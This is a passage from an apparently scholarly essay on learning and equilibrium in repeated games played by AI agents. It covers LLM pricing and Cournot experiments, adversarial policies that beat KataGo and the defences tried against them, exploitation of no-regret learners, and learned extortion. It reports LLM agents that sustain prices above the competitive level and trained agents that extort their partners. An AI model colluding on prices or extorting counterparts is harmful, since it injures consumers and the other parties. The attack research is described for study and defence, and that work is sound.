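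One measure counts a round as a success if the pair's actions belong to either a stage-game equilibrium or a particular cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. The stricter measure counts only the cooperative equilibrium, which is named in the prompt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, its strategy is to cooperate, defect for three rounds after being exploited, and then cooperate again.

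| Share of rounds 190–200 in equilibrium play | Direct choice | Predict, then act | Sample a strategy, then plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium, payoffs known | 100% in four games, 0% in the quality game | 100% in all games | 100% in all games |
| Named equilibrium, payoffs known | 0% in all games | 0% in all games | 99.5 to 100% |
| Any equilibrium, payoffs unknown | 69 to 100% | 60 to 100% | 90.5 to 100% |
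| Named equilibrium, payoffs unknown | 0 to 10% | 0 to 15% | 73 to 79% |

The theory predicts this pattern. Looking one move ahead is enough to reach some equilibrium, but only the agents that planned over many rounds kept to the cooperative one. The differences are very large for experiments with language models, and Kang concludes that modern AI agents can achieve strategic stability through their reasoning abilities, without special training.

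### Where the equilibrium came from

That conclusion goes well beyond the experiments, because the set-up supplies most of what the agents would otherwise have had to work out.

In the sampling procedure, the model only picks a label for the opponent. Ordinary code then simulates each candidate strategy against that label and plays the one that earns most. When payoffs are unknown, code also infers them by Bayesian calculation, from a menu that includes the true ones. The predict-then-act prompt asks the model which action is best for it "in this round". So when one procedure scores 100 percent and the other 0, we are mainly comparing a program that looks ahead with a prompt that directs the model to the current round. Neither procedure tests the case that would matter most for ordinary agents, in which a model with its normal reasoning switched on chooses its own actions and is free to think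 about later rounds.

The prompt also tells the model to "strongly expect" the opponent to follow the named cooperative strategy. Kang acknowledges this, describing the experiment as a test of whether the model can carry out a cooperative plan once it has favourable beliefs. That is reasonable to test, but it takes the hardest part of the problem as given. Beliefs determine which equilibrium the players reach, and Kang wrote the same belief into both players' prompts.

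Separate owners might not agree on what to write in their agents' prompts. In the game between the helper and the recipient, the helper always helps and the recipient always works in the named equilibrium, which gives the helper 2 and the recipient −1 a round. If the recipient never works and the helper helps anyway, both get 0, and this is also an equilibrium. The recipient's owner would prefer this second equilibrium and has no reason to tell its agent to expect the first. Kang's agents played the named equilibrium in 99.5 percent of the scored rounds. This shows how strongly the prompt influenced the recipient, which does worse in that equilibrium than in the other.

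The menu raises Nachbar's problem again. To verify that the assumptions hold, Kang supposes that the opponent is following the cooperative strategy on the menu, and shows that every other strategy on the menu makes a wrong prediction within a few rounds. But the opponent in the experiments is another sampling agent, which infers a label, runs simulations and plays the winner. That strategy isn't on the menu, and it behaves like the cooperative one only if the agent has already settled on cooperating, which is what has to be proved. The theory and experiments also differ in smaller ways. The menu that Kang checks for the Prisoner's Dilemma contains a strategy that punishes forever, while the experiments use the three-round version. The experiments also prompt the model to give recent rounds more weight, whereas a Bayesian trying to identify a fixed strategy would make full use of the early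 rounds too.

Using two copies of one model makes agreement even easier. They share weights, habits and instructions, so if one misreads the record, the other may well misread it the same way. This comes close to assuming the common prior that Ismail complained nobody could explain. The rematching experiments with pricing agents show how much can depend on what the agents have in common, but Kang did not pair Qwen with a different model or with a copy that had received different expectations.

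In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two of the four outcomes count as "any equilibrium", so agents choosing at random would score 50 percent. A pair that always defects scores 0 on the named equilibrium but is in equilibrium in both the stage game and the repeated game. The scores also don't measure how agents would respond to a deviation, so two agents that cooperated unconditionally would score 100 percent even though either could gain by defecting.

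A small model can read a record of up to 200 rounds and reliably pick out a strategy that fits it, at least when the prompt points to the right answer. A simple planner can then keep a pair of such agents on a cooperative path. The runs with unknown payoffs were a harder test because wrong payoff estimates could have misled the planners. In those runs, the agents stayed on the path about three-quarters of the time.

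### Cooperation that may or may not be an equilibrium

Other experiments let the model choose its action, and in some of them agents do not play the stage-game equilibrium. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), copies of Google's Gemini Pro played two games. In one, agents bid for a resource, and each gets a share proportional to its bid. In the other, a Cournot game, firms choose how much to produce, and profit per unit falls as total output rises.

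The agents' play depended heavily on their instructions. When agents were told to maximise their payoff in the current round and ignore the future, they played best responses and converged to the Nash equilibrium. When they were told to maximise their total payoff over many rounds, they changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on where they started. When the prompt didn't mention the number of rounds, they became unstable, as if switching at random between short-term and long-term play.

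Yao and colleagues then gave the bidding agents a prompt that explained the benefit of everyone bidding less and suggested signaling with a low bid, matching low bids, and punishing exploitation. In the Nash equilibrium, two agents that each valued the whole resource at 2 would bid 0.5 and earn 0.5 each. With this prompt, the agents cut their bids over several ten-round runs and settled near the highest total payoff. If both bid 0.1, for instance, each earns 0.9. Neither bid is a best response in the stage game, since an agent facing a bid of 0.1 could earn about 1.2 by bidding 0.35.

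Whether this is a failure to reach equilibrium depends on which game the equilibrium belongs to. In the Cournot game, a firm that produces x while its rival produces y earns x(15 − x − y). In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both firms produce 5 and earn 25. If both produce 3.75, they earn about 28.1, but either could then earn 31.6 for one round by producing 5.625.

| What the two firms do | Profit each per round | Equilibrium of the stage game? | Equilibrium of the endless repeated game? |
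|---|---|---|---|
| Produce 5 in every round | 25 | Yes | Yes |
| Produce 3.75, but switch to 5 forever if the other produces more | 28.1 | No | Yes, if the next round's payoff has a weight of at least 0.53 |
| Produce 3.75 whatever the other does | 28.1 | No | No |

The last two pairs leave identical records because they differ only in what they would do after a deviation, and neither pair deviates during play. To tell them apart, researchers have to force a deviation, as Calvano and colleagues did with their pricing agents.

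In one test by Yao and colleagues, two agents each started with an output of 5 and gradually cut it to 3.75 by the fifth round, one conceding first and the other following. The researchers then made one agent's opponent produce 5.625. The agent raised its output to 5, then returned to 3.75 when the opponent cut its output to 2.5. Yao and colleagues interpret this as retaliation followed by forgiveness.

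Some of the increase was ordinary self-interest, because the most profitable output against 5.625 is about 4.7. The agent produced slightly more than that, slightly reducing its own profit, so part of the increase seems to have been punishment. A firm whose rival produces 5 can still earn 25, which is 3.1 less than it earns from cooperation. Overproducing for one round gains it 3.5, so one round of this punishment is not quite enough to deter it. Whether the agents were in equilibrium depends on how long the punishment would have lasted if the opponent had not made amends, which the test doesn't show.

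The last rounds also suggest that the agents had been holding back for the sake of future profits. They knew which round was the last, and a firm has no selfish reason to hold back in a final round. One agent began to produce more in round nine, and in the final round an agent produced 5.25, the best response to the 4.5 it had just seen. But in a game with a known end, rational firms that make only threats they would be willing to carry out should produce 5 from the beginning, because cooperation in each round depends on cooperation in the next. The agents instead cooperated until near the end.

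Yao and colleagues propose fairness as a different explanation. They fit a formula in which an agent cares about the other's profit and dislikes unequal outputs. Such an agent would be playing a different stage game, and producing 3.75 could be an equilibrium of that game without any threats. The agents often mention fairness in their written reasoning. But the formula has two adjustable weights to explain one decision per round, so it can match almost any behaviour, and a real concern for fairness should not vanish in the last round. A better argument for their view is that cooperation broke down in larger groups when agents saw only the total output. An agent can calculate its own profit from the total, but can't tell who is being unfair. It also can't tell whom to punish, so a strategic explanation fits this result almost as well.

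Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, gave their agents much less help. The agents, including some based on the now very old GPT-4, chose both how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. They saw their own past decisions, total production, prices and profits, but not the formulas that connected them. Against rivals that always played the Nash equilibrium, or that played a best response to recent results, the models made close to optimal decisions. Against each other they produced less than in the Nash equilibrium, and prices sometimes reached 200 percent of the Nash price. (The abstract puts it at 200 percent above, which would be three times the Nash price.)

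Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the models cannot simply have been bad at optimising, since they did well against the other rivals. The models' investment decisions, which affect only their own costs, were also closer to the optimum than their production decisions. In markets with several firms of different sizes, the smaller firms often produced as much as in the Nash equilibrium or more, so the models did not generally produce too little.

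This is good evidence that the low output was a response to the other agents, but it does not establish an equilibrium of the repeated game. A rival that always does the same thing is much easier to learn about than one that is also learning, and two cautious agents might both keep production low because neither has raised it for long enough to see the benefit. Settling the question would require freezing one agent's weights and instructions and searching for the most profitable way to play against it over many rounds, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did for their pricing tables. This is much harder with a language model because its response can depend on the entire history of play.

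A regulator may not need to know whether the high prices were an equilibrium. When Deshpande and Jacobson required only the few largest firms to play best responses, prices across the market returned to about the Nash level, even though the smaller firms still used language models. A firm under that rule can neither punish its rivals nor hold back from competing in the hope that they do the same, so the rule works in either case.

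## What happens when a fixed policy meets an opponent that keeps adapting?

An agent that can't adapt is committed to its policy, whether or not its developer intended it. An opponent that can adapt may learn the policy and respond to it. In some games this greatly reduces the fixed agent's payoff, while in others the fixed agent earns more than it could by learning.

### A small bias over ten thousand rounds

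Suppose a developer freezes an agent that plays rock 40 percent of the time and paper and scissors 30 percent each, whatever has happened so far. A win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40 percent of the rounds and loses 30 percent, so it gains an average of 0.1 points per round, or 1,000 points over 10,000 rounds.

If the agent ran Hedge instead, its expected loss would be at most about 148, the bound on Hedge's regret for a game of this length with these payoffs. Its expected loss can't exceed its regret because the payoffs of rock, paper and scissors against any move add up to zero, so at least one of them, played every round, would have broken even or better over the whole game. The frozen agent's losses exceed this worst-case bound only after about 220 rounds.

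Even if the opponent starts with no information about the bias, it can expect to win at least 852 from the frozen agent by running Hedge itself.

The frozen agent's exploitability, or average loss to a best response, is 0.1 per round. The equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero, so freezing it does no harm. Freezing is dangerous when training has left mistakes the developer doesn't know about. This happened with the frozen pricing agents, where a best response earned 17.5 percent more than the learned policy.

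### Teaching the opponent

Shoham and colleagues give a game in which a fixed policy helps the player who adopts it. Row's payoffs come first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Row earns 1 more from Down than from Up, whatever Column does. But if Row always plays Down, Column learns to play Left, and Row gets 2. If Row always plays Up, Column learns to play Right, and Row gets 3. Column's payoff also rises, from 1 to 2. Shoham and colleagues conclude that learning can't be separated from teaching when several agents adapt to each other.

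A no-regret learner can't teach its opponent to expect Up. Down always earns exactly 1 more than Up, so Row's regret equals the number of rounds in which it plays Up. An agent that always plays Up earns 3 per round with a regret of 1 per round, while an agent that always plays Down earns 2 per round with no regret. Regret is calculated with the opponent's past moves held fixed, so it doesn't account for how the opponent would have responded to a different policy.

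Economists analyse such situations with the Stackelberg model. A leader publicly commits to a strategy, which may be mixed, and a follower plays a best response. The Stackelberg value is the most the leader can get this way. It is never less than the leader's payoff in a Nash equilibrium, because the leader could always commit to its equilibrium strategy.

Row can earn more than 3 as a leader. If it plays Up with probability q, Column gets 1 − q from Left and 2q from Right, so Column prefers Right when q is above 1/3. By playing Up just over a third of the time, Row earns almost 3.67. Column then gets about 0.67, less than the 1 it gets when Row always plays Down. So a leader can use commitment to benefit both players or to take more for itself.

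Frozen weights help make a commitment credible. If Row kept learning from its own payoffs, it would switch to Down, which earns 4 against Right, and Column would then go back to Left. But commitment works only if the opponent adapts. In Chicken, committing to dare earns nothing against another frozen agent that always dares.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In a two-player zero-sum game, the Stackelberg value equals the value of the game. A fixed policy therefore can't gain by teaching a competent opponent and can at best avoid being exploited. The best-studied example is KataGo, an open-source program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

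*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see its weights. KataGo searches ahead before each move, and the amount of search is measured in "visits". Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. At that setting, the adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. Its training used about 14 percent as much compute as KataGo's.

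The adversary loses to amateurs at Go, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

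If self-play had reached an equilibrium, no such attack would work. KataGo may have kept this weakness because its training opponent was a copy of itself, which misjudged rings in the same way and so had no reason to attack them. Its mistaken evaluations would then have survived because play didn't test them, much like the beliefs in a self-confirming equilibrium. Searching further ahead helps, but it isn't learning from play. KataGo starts every game with the same network and no memory of earlier games, so it can keep losing to the same attack.

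### Defences against new attacks

KataGo's developers responded by training it on the attack. Since December 2022, a small share of its self-play games, initially 0.08 percent, have started from positions in which a player is carrying out the ring attack. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it began to win again.

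*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on later KataGo networks and tests of two more defences. The first defence alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which detects local patterns, with a transformer trained from scratch. The table combines these results with those of Wang and colleagues and one figure from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research by the nonprofit FAR.AI.

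| Network attacked | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
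| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence worked much better against old attacks than against new ones. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes much less compute than finding it. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. But the defender has to stop every possible attack, because the attacker needs only one that works. The ninth adversary needed only about a quarter of the compute that had gone into the network it attacked.

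The defences did make attacks harder. A separate adversary trained against the nine-round network won 81 percent of games when the network used 512 visits, but only 4 percent when it used 4,096. A different attack, which tricks KataGo into giving away two stones, also became less effective when KataGo searched more.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defender could also update itself during play, while adversaries search for a weakness. Even choosing between frozen policies might help. Suppose a Go server can use either KataGo or a program that plays like a decent amateur, and chooses between them before each game with EXP3, the version of Hedge that uses only the results of the actions it takes. If the amateur program would win 95 of 100 games against the original adversary, the server can expect to win at least 78, whereas KataGo alone would win about three. An adversary could overcome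 this defence by learning to beat the amateur program too, though that might require it to become good at Go.

It is unclear how well these attacks would work now. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked was from May 2024, and KataGo's training site lists stronger ones from March and April 2026. KataGo has also released transformer networks, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. Changing the architecture may not be enough to stop the attacks, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was also vulnerable, though they don't rule out that a much deeper one would do better. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says that Go programs still struggle with circular groups, among other things.

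A strong human player can also adapt to KataGo without this trick. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against it with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points. He lost the first game badly. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) describes how, in the second, he chose an opening that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that he won that game and the third. Only Shin could change his plan between games, but three games are too few to tell how much this mattered, and the head start was large.

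### Leading a learner

Making an agent adapt during play creates a different problem, because an opponent that knows how the agent learns can exploit it. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies how a player, called the optimizer, should play against a no-regret learner.

In a long enough game against a no-regret learner, an optimizer can provably get an average payoff arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value, provided that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated (never better than some alternative and sometimes worse). The optimizer doesn't need to know which no-regret algorithm the learner uses, because it only has to play its Stackelberg strategy, adjusted slightly so that the learner strictly prefers the desired response.

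In the game from Shoham and colleagues, suppose Row plays Up 40 percent of the time. Right then earns Column 0.8 on average and Left earns 0.6, so Column's expected regret rises by 0.2 each time it plays Left. If Column runs Hedge for 10,000 rounds, its regret is at most about 118, so it plays Left in at most about 590 rounds on average. Row's expected payoff is therefore at least 3.48 per round, close to its Stackelberg value of 3.67.

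If Column had been unable to learn and had always played Left, Row's best response would have been Down, and Column would have got 1 instead of about 0.8. Both players would prefer to be the leader, but a player that always adapts lets the other lead.

Deng and colleagues also proved that the optimizer can't get noticeably more than its Stackelberg value in a long game if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number or the learner has only two actions. No-regret learning is therefore safe in rock-paper-scissors. But when the learner has three actions and the payoffs don't always add up to the same number, the optimizer can sometimes do much better. The following game is their example, with 0.1 in place of a number that shrinks as the game gets longer. The optimizer chooses the row, and its payoffs come first.

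| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The optimizer profits only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If the optimizer commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Mid, and the optimizer loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, the optimizer's average payoff can't be positive, whatever the learner does.

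Suppose the learner runs Hedge for 10,000 rounds, and the optimizer plays Top for the first 5,000 and Bottom for the rest. Halfway through, Hedge's totals are 500 for Left, −5,000 for Mid and 0 for Right. Each round of Bottom then lowers Left's total by 1 and raises Mid's by 1. Left falls behind Right after 500 rounds, but Mid takes all 5,000 to catch up. In between, Hedge mostly plays Right, although Mid is the best response to Bottom. With the step size that gives the best guarantee for a game of this length, the optimizer averages about 0.8 a round.

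Hedge does well by the standard of ordinary regret. Its regret over the whole game is about 28, far below the guaranteed limit of 148. Always playing Mid would have earned the learner nothing overall, because gains in the second half would have cancelled losses in the first.

The same method works against any algorithm that Deng and colleagues call mean-based, meaning that it rarely plays an action whose total past payoff is well below the best action's. Hedge, follow-the-perturbed-leader and EXP3 are all mean-based, so a developer who trains a transformer to imitate Hedge also gives it this weakness.

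### The regret that limits the loss

The problem shows up in the learner's swap regret, because the learner would have earned about 4,000 more, or 0.4 per round, if it had played Mid every time it played Right. Deng and colleagues proved that if a learner's swap regret per round shrinks to zero, the optimizer's average payoff can't stay above the Stackelberg value.

We can see why by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. Low swap regret means that in nearly all rounds, the learner's action was close to a best response to the optimizer's average strategy in that group. Each such group therefore resembles a Stackelberg game in which the optimizer committed to that average strategy, so it can't give the optimizer much more than the Stackelberg value. According to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), the optimizer's best policy in the long run is then to play its Stackelberg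 strategy in every round, so it gains nothing by switching from Top to Bottom halfway through.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any algorithm without low swap regret, there is some game in which an optimizer can get substantially more than its Stackelberg value per round on average. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that even when the learner has low swap regret, the optimizer's advantage can disappear very slowly, and that learners need stronger guarantees in games with private information or several moves.

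Low swap regret also doesn't prevent the optimizer from getting the Stackelberg value itself. In the game from Shoham and colleagues, Column has only two actions, so its swap regret is low whenever its ordinary regret is, and Row can still hold Column to about 0.67. If both players use algorithms with low swap regret, either can usually guarantee its own Stackelberg value by switching from its algorithm to leading. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) concludes that at least one player has a reason to do this unless both already get close to their Stackelberg values.

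Leading several learners is harder than leading one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two learners in which the optimizer gets strictly less than its Stackelberg value. The usual definition of that value assumes the followers respond with a Nash equilibrium among themselves, but no-regret learners may settle into correlated play that is worse for the optimizer.

These results assume that the optimizer knows the game and has a long time to exploit the learner. But training can also produce agents that extort partners that learn in context, so a theorist may not need to design the strategy.

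### People and machines that adapt at different speeds

*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) tested how the way a machine adapts affects who leads. Each participant moved a mouse or touched a screen to make a bar as short as possible. The bar's height showed the participant's cost, which depended on both their own action and a machine action they couldn't see. The machine had its own cost to minimise, and the two players' interests partly conflicted. Each of the three experiments used a different group of 20 people.

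In the first experiment, the machine adjusted its action by gradient descent while the person was moving. Play ended up near the Nash equilibrium when the machine adapted slowest, and near the Stackelberg equilibrium, with the person as leader and the machine as follower, when it adapted fastest. The person's cost was lower at the fastest speed.

The Cournot game from the previous section, in which a firm earns x(15 − x − y), shows how this can happen. If the rival adjusts very slowly, the firm can treat the rival's output y as fixed, and both firms gradually move towards the Nash equilibrium, where each earns 25. If the rival instantly switches to its best response, (15 − x)/2, the firm can take this into account and produce 7.5. The rival then produces 3.75, so the firm earns about 28.1 and the rival about 14.1.

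The speed of adaptation matters here only because people respond to more than the machine's current action. Chasnov and colleagues point out that if both sides used gradient descent and each treated the other's action as fixed, changing their speeds wouldn't change the points where play can settle. The participants could discover the machine's response without seeing it, by moving and watching what happened to the bar.

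In each trial of the second experiment, the machine committed to a rule that set its action to a fixed multiple of the person's action plus a constant. It compared trials with different constants to estimate how the person responded, then chose the best rule given that estimate. Over repeated trials, the players' rules moved from the Stackelberg equilibrium towards one in which each player is right about how the other responds and chooses its own rule accordingly. Building a better model of the person therefore left the machine worse off and the person better off.

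In the third experiment, the machine tried two slightly different multiples, measured its own cost under each, and moved towards the better one, without modelling the person. This is a policy gradient applied to the rule. After several updates, play had moved from the Stackelberg equilibrium to about the best outcome the machine could get, and the person's cost had risen. People still chose good actions given the bar's behaviour, which the machine had changed.

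This last procedure combines both kinds of learning. The machine's rule stayed fixed during each trial while the person adapted to it, and the machine updated the rule between trials. A frozen policy can lead in the same way by committing to a rule for responding to its opponent instead of to a single action. Developers can choose that rule through training if they measure payoffs after the opponent has adapted. In the game from Shoham and colleagues, a developer who did this would find that Up gives Row the higher payoff, while one who trained Row against a fixed Column would always find Down better.

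The experiments used simple games, and the participants knew only that they should shorten the bar. A participant who realised that the machine was adjusting its rule to their behaviour might have accepted a taller bar for a few trials to teach the machine a different rule.

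## Can training select ways of adapting that are in equilibrium with one another?

Training-time learning and in-play learning can work together. Slow changes to the weights select a policy that adapts quickly to its partner within each episode. A developer who trains agents this way is in effect choosing a learning rule, so we can ask whether the rules that training selects are in equilibrium. If they are, no agent could do better by adapting differently while its partner's way of adapting stayed the same.

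### Equilibrium between learning rules

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) formalized this idea in *Efficient learning equilibrium*. They argue that agents with different designers have no reason to share a learning rule, and that choosing a rule is a move in a game between the designers. In their model, two players repeat a game whose payoffs neither knows at the start. Two learning rules form a learning equilibrium if, whatever the payoffs are, neither player can raise its long-run average payoff by switching rules while the other keeps its own.

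The equilibrium is efficient if, within a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of actions and the precision required, both players earn nearly as much as in some Nash equilibrium of the stage game and a player who deviates gains almost nothing.

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that such a pair of rules exists if each player sees the other's actions and payoffs. With k actions each, the players spend the first k² rounds trying every combination. They then compute a Nash equilibrium of the resulting game, using a shared rule to choose between equilibria, and play it from then on. If one player deviates, the other tries to minimize the deviator's payoff instead of maximizing its own. The punishing player can start before it knows all the payoffs, by assuming that every untried combination would give the deviator nothing. Its play then either keeps the deviator's payoff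 low or reveals a new payoff, which can happen at most k² times.

In Chicken, the exploration takes four rounds. Suppose the shared rule selects the equilibrium in which Row dares. Column then gets 2 a round and can't get more by deviating, because Row punishes deviation by continuing to dare, and Column gets at most 2 a round when Row always dares.

"Efficient" has only its technical meaning here. For an error of 1 in a game with Chicken's payoffs, the proof allows more than 60 million rounds for punishment. In Chicken itself, though, the punishment works as soon as the drivers know the payoffs.

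If players can't see each other's payoffs, a learning equilibrium may not exist. Brafman and Tennenholtz show this with two games that look identical to Row, the player whose payoffs are listed first.

| | Game A: Left | Game A: Right | Game B: Left | Game B: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 6, 0 | 0, 100 | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 5, −100 | 1, 500 | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

In game A, Column always does better with Right, so the only equilibrium is Down and Right. In game B, Column always does better with Left, so the only equilibrium is Up and Left. A good pair of rules must find each game's equilibrium. But Column can behave in game B exactly as it would in game A. Row can't tell the two games apart and learns to play Down, so Column gets 10 instead of 9 and Row gets 1 instead of 6. A supplier's agent could mislead a retailer's agent about its costs in a similar way.

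One exception is a game in which both players always receive the same payoff. They can play at random for long enough to try every combination of actions and then repeat whatever worked best. Neither has any reason to deviate, even if each sees only its own action and payoff.

### Who puts the rules in equilibrium?

In their reply to Shoham and colleagues, Fudenberg and Levine object that it begs the question to assume that players' learning rules start out in equilibrium with each other, a complaint that goes back to David Kreps and Fudenberg. The approach assumes at the level of rules what we wanted to explain at the level of actions. Such an equilibrium restricts all the rules jointly, and Fudenberg and Levine see no reason to think that players would start with rules that satisfy the restriction.

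Brafman and Tennenholtz's method can fail when two owners use versions that select different equilibria. Suppose both owners use it in Chicken, but Row's version selects the equilibrium in which Row dares, while Column's selects the one in which Column dares. After four exploratory rounds, both players dare. Each sees the other depart from the plan and responds with the prescribed punishment, which is also to dare, so they crash in every later round. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest that a mediator could recommend rules to both players, who would be free to ignore them, but this leaves open why both owners would listen to the same mediator.

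Giving up on equilibrium between learning rules is also unsatisfactory. In *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) point out that if one player uses fictitious play, a patient opponent can often do better by teaching that player than by using fictitious play too. They assume that players meet the same opponents repeatedly yet act myopically, which they call "a fairly unsavory combination". If a learning rule is a bad response to itself, we need a reason why players would keep using it.

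Joint training could make it unnecessary to assume that the rules agents bring to deployment are in equilibrium, because agents learn those rules during training. Gradient updates might lead two agents from random weights to a pair of rules that are best responses to each other.

This would be a good answer for agents that trained together, provided that training reaches an equilibrium. The obstacles to convergence remain when agents choose whole learning rules instead of single actions. Fudenberg and Levine's objection applies in full to agents from different developers, because no common process has fitted their rules to each other. Joint training also doesn't explain the developers' choice of training method. If one developer's agent follows a simple policy gradient, a rival might profit from an agent that deliberately influences those updates.

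### Training with a mixed pool

Weis and colleagues jointly trained agents to play a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2.

Each learning agent played half its episodes against another learner and half against one of the fixed strategies defined by five probabilities, with no label showing which kind of opponent it faced. All the learning agents used a small recurrent network, which reads the history one round at a time and keeps a running summary of it.

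Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. One was A2C, a standard policy-gradient method that trains each agent independently. The other, which they introduced, is called Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). A PPI agent's network learns to predict everything in its recorded episodes, including the agent's own actions. To choose a move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds, which gives an estimated value Q(h, a) for each action a after history h. It then plays a with a probability proportional to

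p(a | h) exp(βQ(h, a)),

where p(a | h) is the network's prediction of what the agent will do, and β is a small positive number. This makes actions with better simulated results somewhat more likely. The researchers then train a fresh network on all the episodes so far, so that it learns to predict the improved behaviour, and repeat the process 30 times.

In experiments with 10 random seeds, the agents learned to cooperate with each other under both methods. They received no reward for their partner's payoff and had no information about how their partner learned.

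Two variants of the experiment ended in mutual defection instead. In one, the researchers told each agent at the start of an episode whether it was facing a fixed strategy or another learner, and if it was a fixed strategy, they also gave the agent that strategy's cooperation probabilities. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies, so each agent trained only with another learner.

The first variant is more informative because the agents met the same mixture of opponents as before. An agent that knows its opponent's probabilities can play a best response from the first round, without having to learn from the opponent's moves. It also knows when it is facing a learner, so it can develop a separate policy for that case, much as if it had trained only with learners. The second variant is a less controlled comparison for PPI because the network's initial training data also changed, from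 games between random fixed strategies to purely random moves.

### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

To find out why the mixed pool works, Weis and colleagues split the process into steps. They began with an agent that had trained only against fixed strategies and had learned to find a best response within each episode. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort the frozen one.

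Extortion in this sense means making cooperation worthwhile for a partner while keeping most of the gains. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such strategies in 2012. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 0.6 if its partner cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. Each time the partner cooperates, the partner gives up 1 and gets back 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average in the next round. A partner that works this out will cooperate almost every time and average only 0.2 a round. The extorter averages 1.4, more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation.

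Extortion doesn't work on an agent that always defects, since both players then get 0. The frozen agent is vulnerable because it looks for the best response to each opponent, and the best response to an extorter is to cooperate. An opponent that is still changing its weights can therefore exploit the frozen agent's skill at in-play learning.

The new PPI agent averaged about 0.9, slightly less than full mutual cooperation would have given it, although it took more than an equal share. The equivalent A2C agent averaged about 1.25 against a frozen A2C agent. Weis and colleagues suggest that either the frozen PPI agent was harder to exploit or A2C found a better way to exploit its target. The A2C agent behaved irregularly, and they think it had learned a complicated adversarial trick instead of ordinary extortion.

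In the next step, two extorters trained against each other, and both became more cooperative. The 60 percent rule shows why this can happen. If two agents both use it and begin by cooperating, cooperation soon dies out, and each earns only about 2.5 points over the whole game. If one of them instead always cooperates after the other has cooperated, its own total rises to 3 and its partner's to 6. If the partner then does the same, they cooperate throughout and get 100 each. Each agent gains by becoming more generous because its partner's rule, though unfair, still rewards cooperation.

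Weis and colleagues saw this effect within episodes, as each agent drew more cooperation from the other, and across weight updates, as training reinforced the change. The PPI agents reached cooperation. The A2C agents moved towards it, but some runs later fell back into mutual defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. The A2C runs used only five seeds.

In the mixed pool, the same agents play all these parts. They have to keep adapting during each episode to do well against the fixed strategies, and this leaves them open to extortion by the other learners. Through weight updates, they learn to extort, and then to cooperate with others that are also trying to extort. Agents examined partway through training fit this account. They tried to extort each other at the start of an episode and cooperated more as it went on. If the opponent turned out to be a fixed strategy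 that did not reciprocate, they mostly defected.

### Two speeds by design

Earlier methods assigned fast and slow learning to different agents. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained "naive" agents alongside "learning-aware" ones. A naive agent sees only the current episode and updates its weights after every batch of episodes. A learning-aware agent sees a long series of episodes, during which its partner's policy changes, and updates its weights only when the series is over. Its training therefore rewards moves that lead the partner to learn something useful to the agent.

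| | Learning-aware policy gradients | Mixed-pool training |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast learning** | Naive agents change their weights between batches of episodes | Every learning agent adapts in context within an episode |
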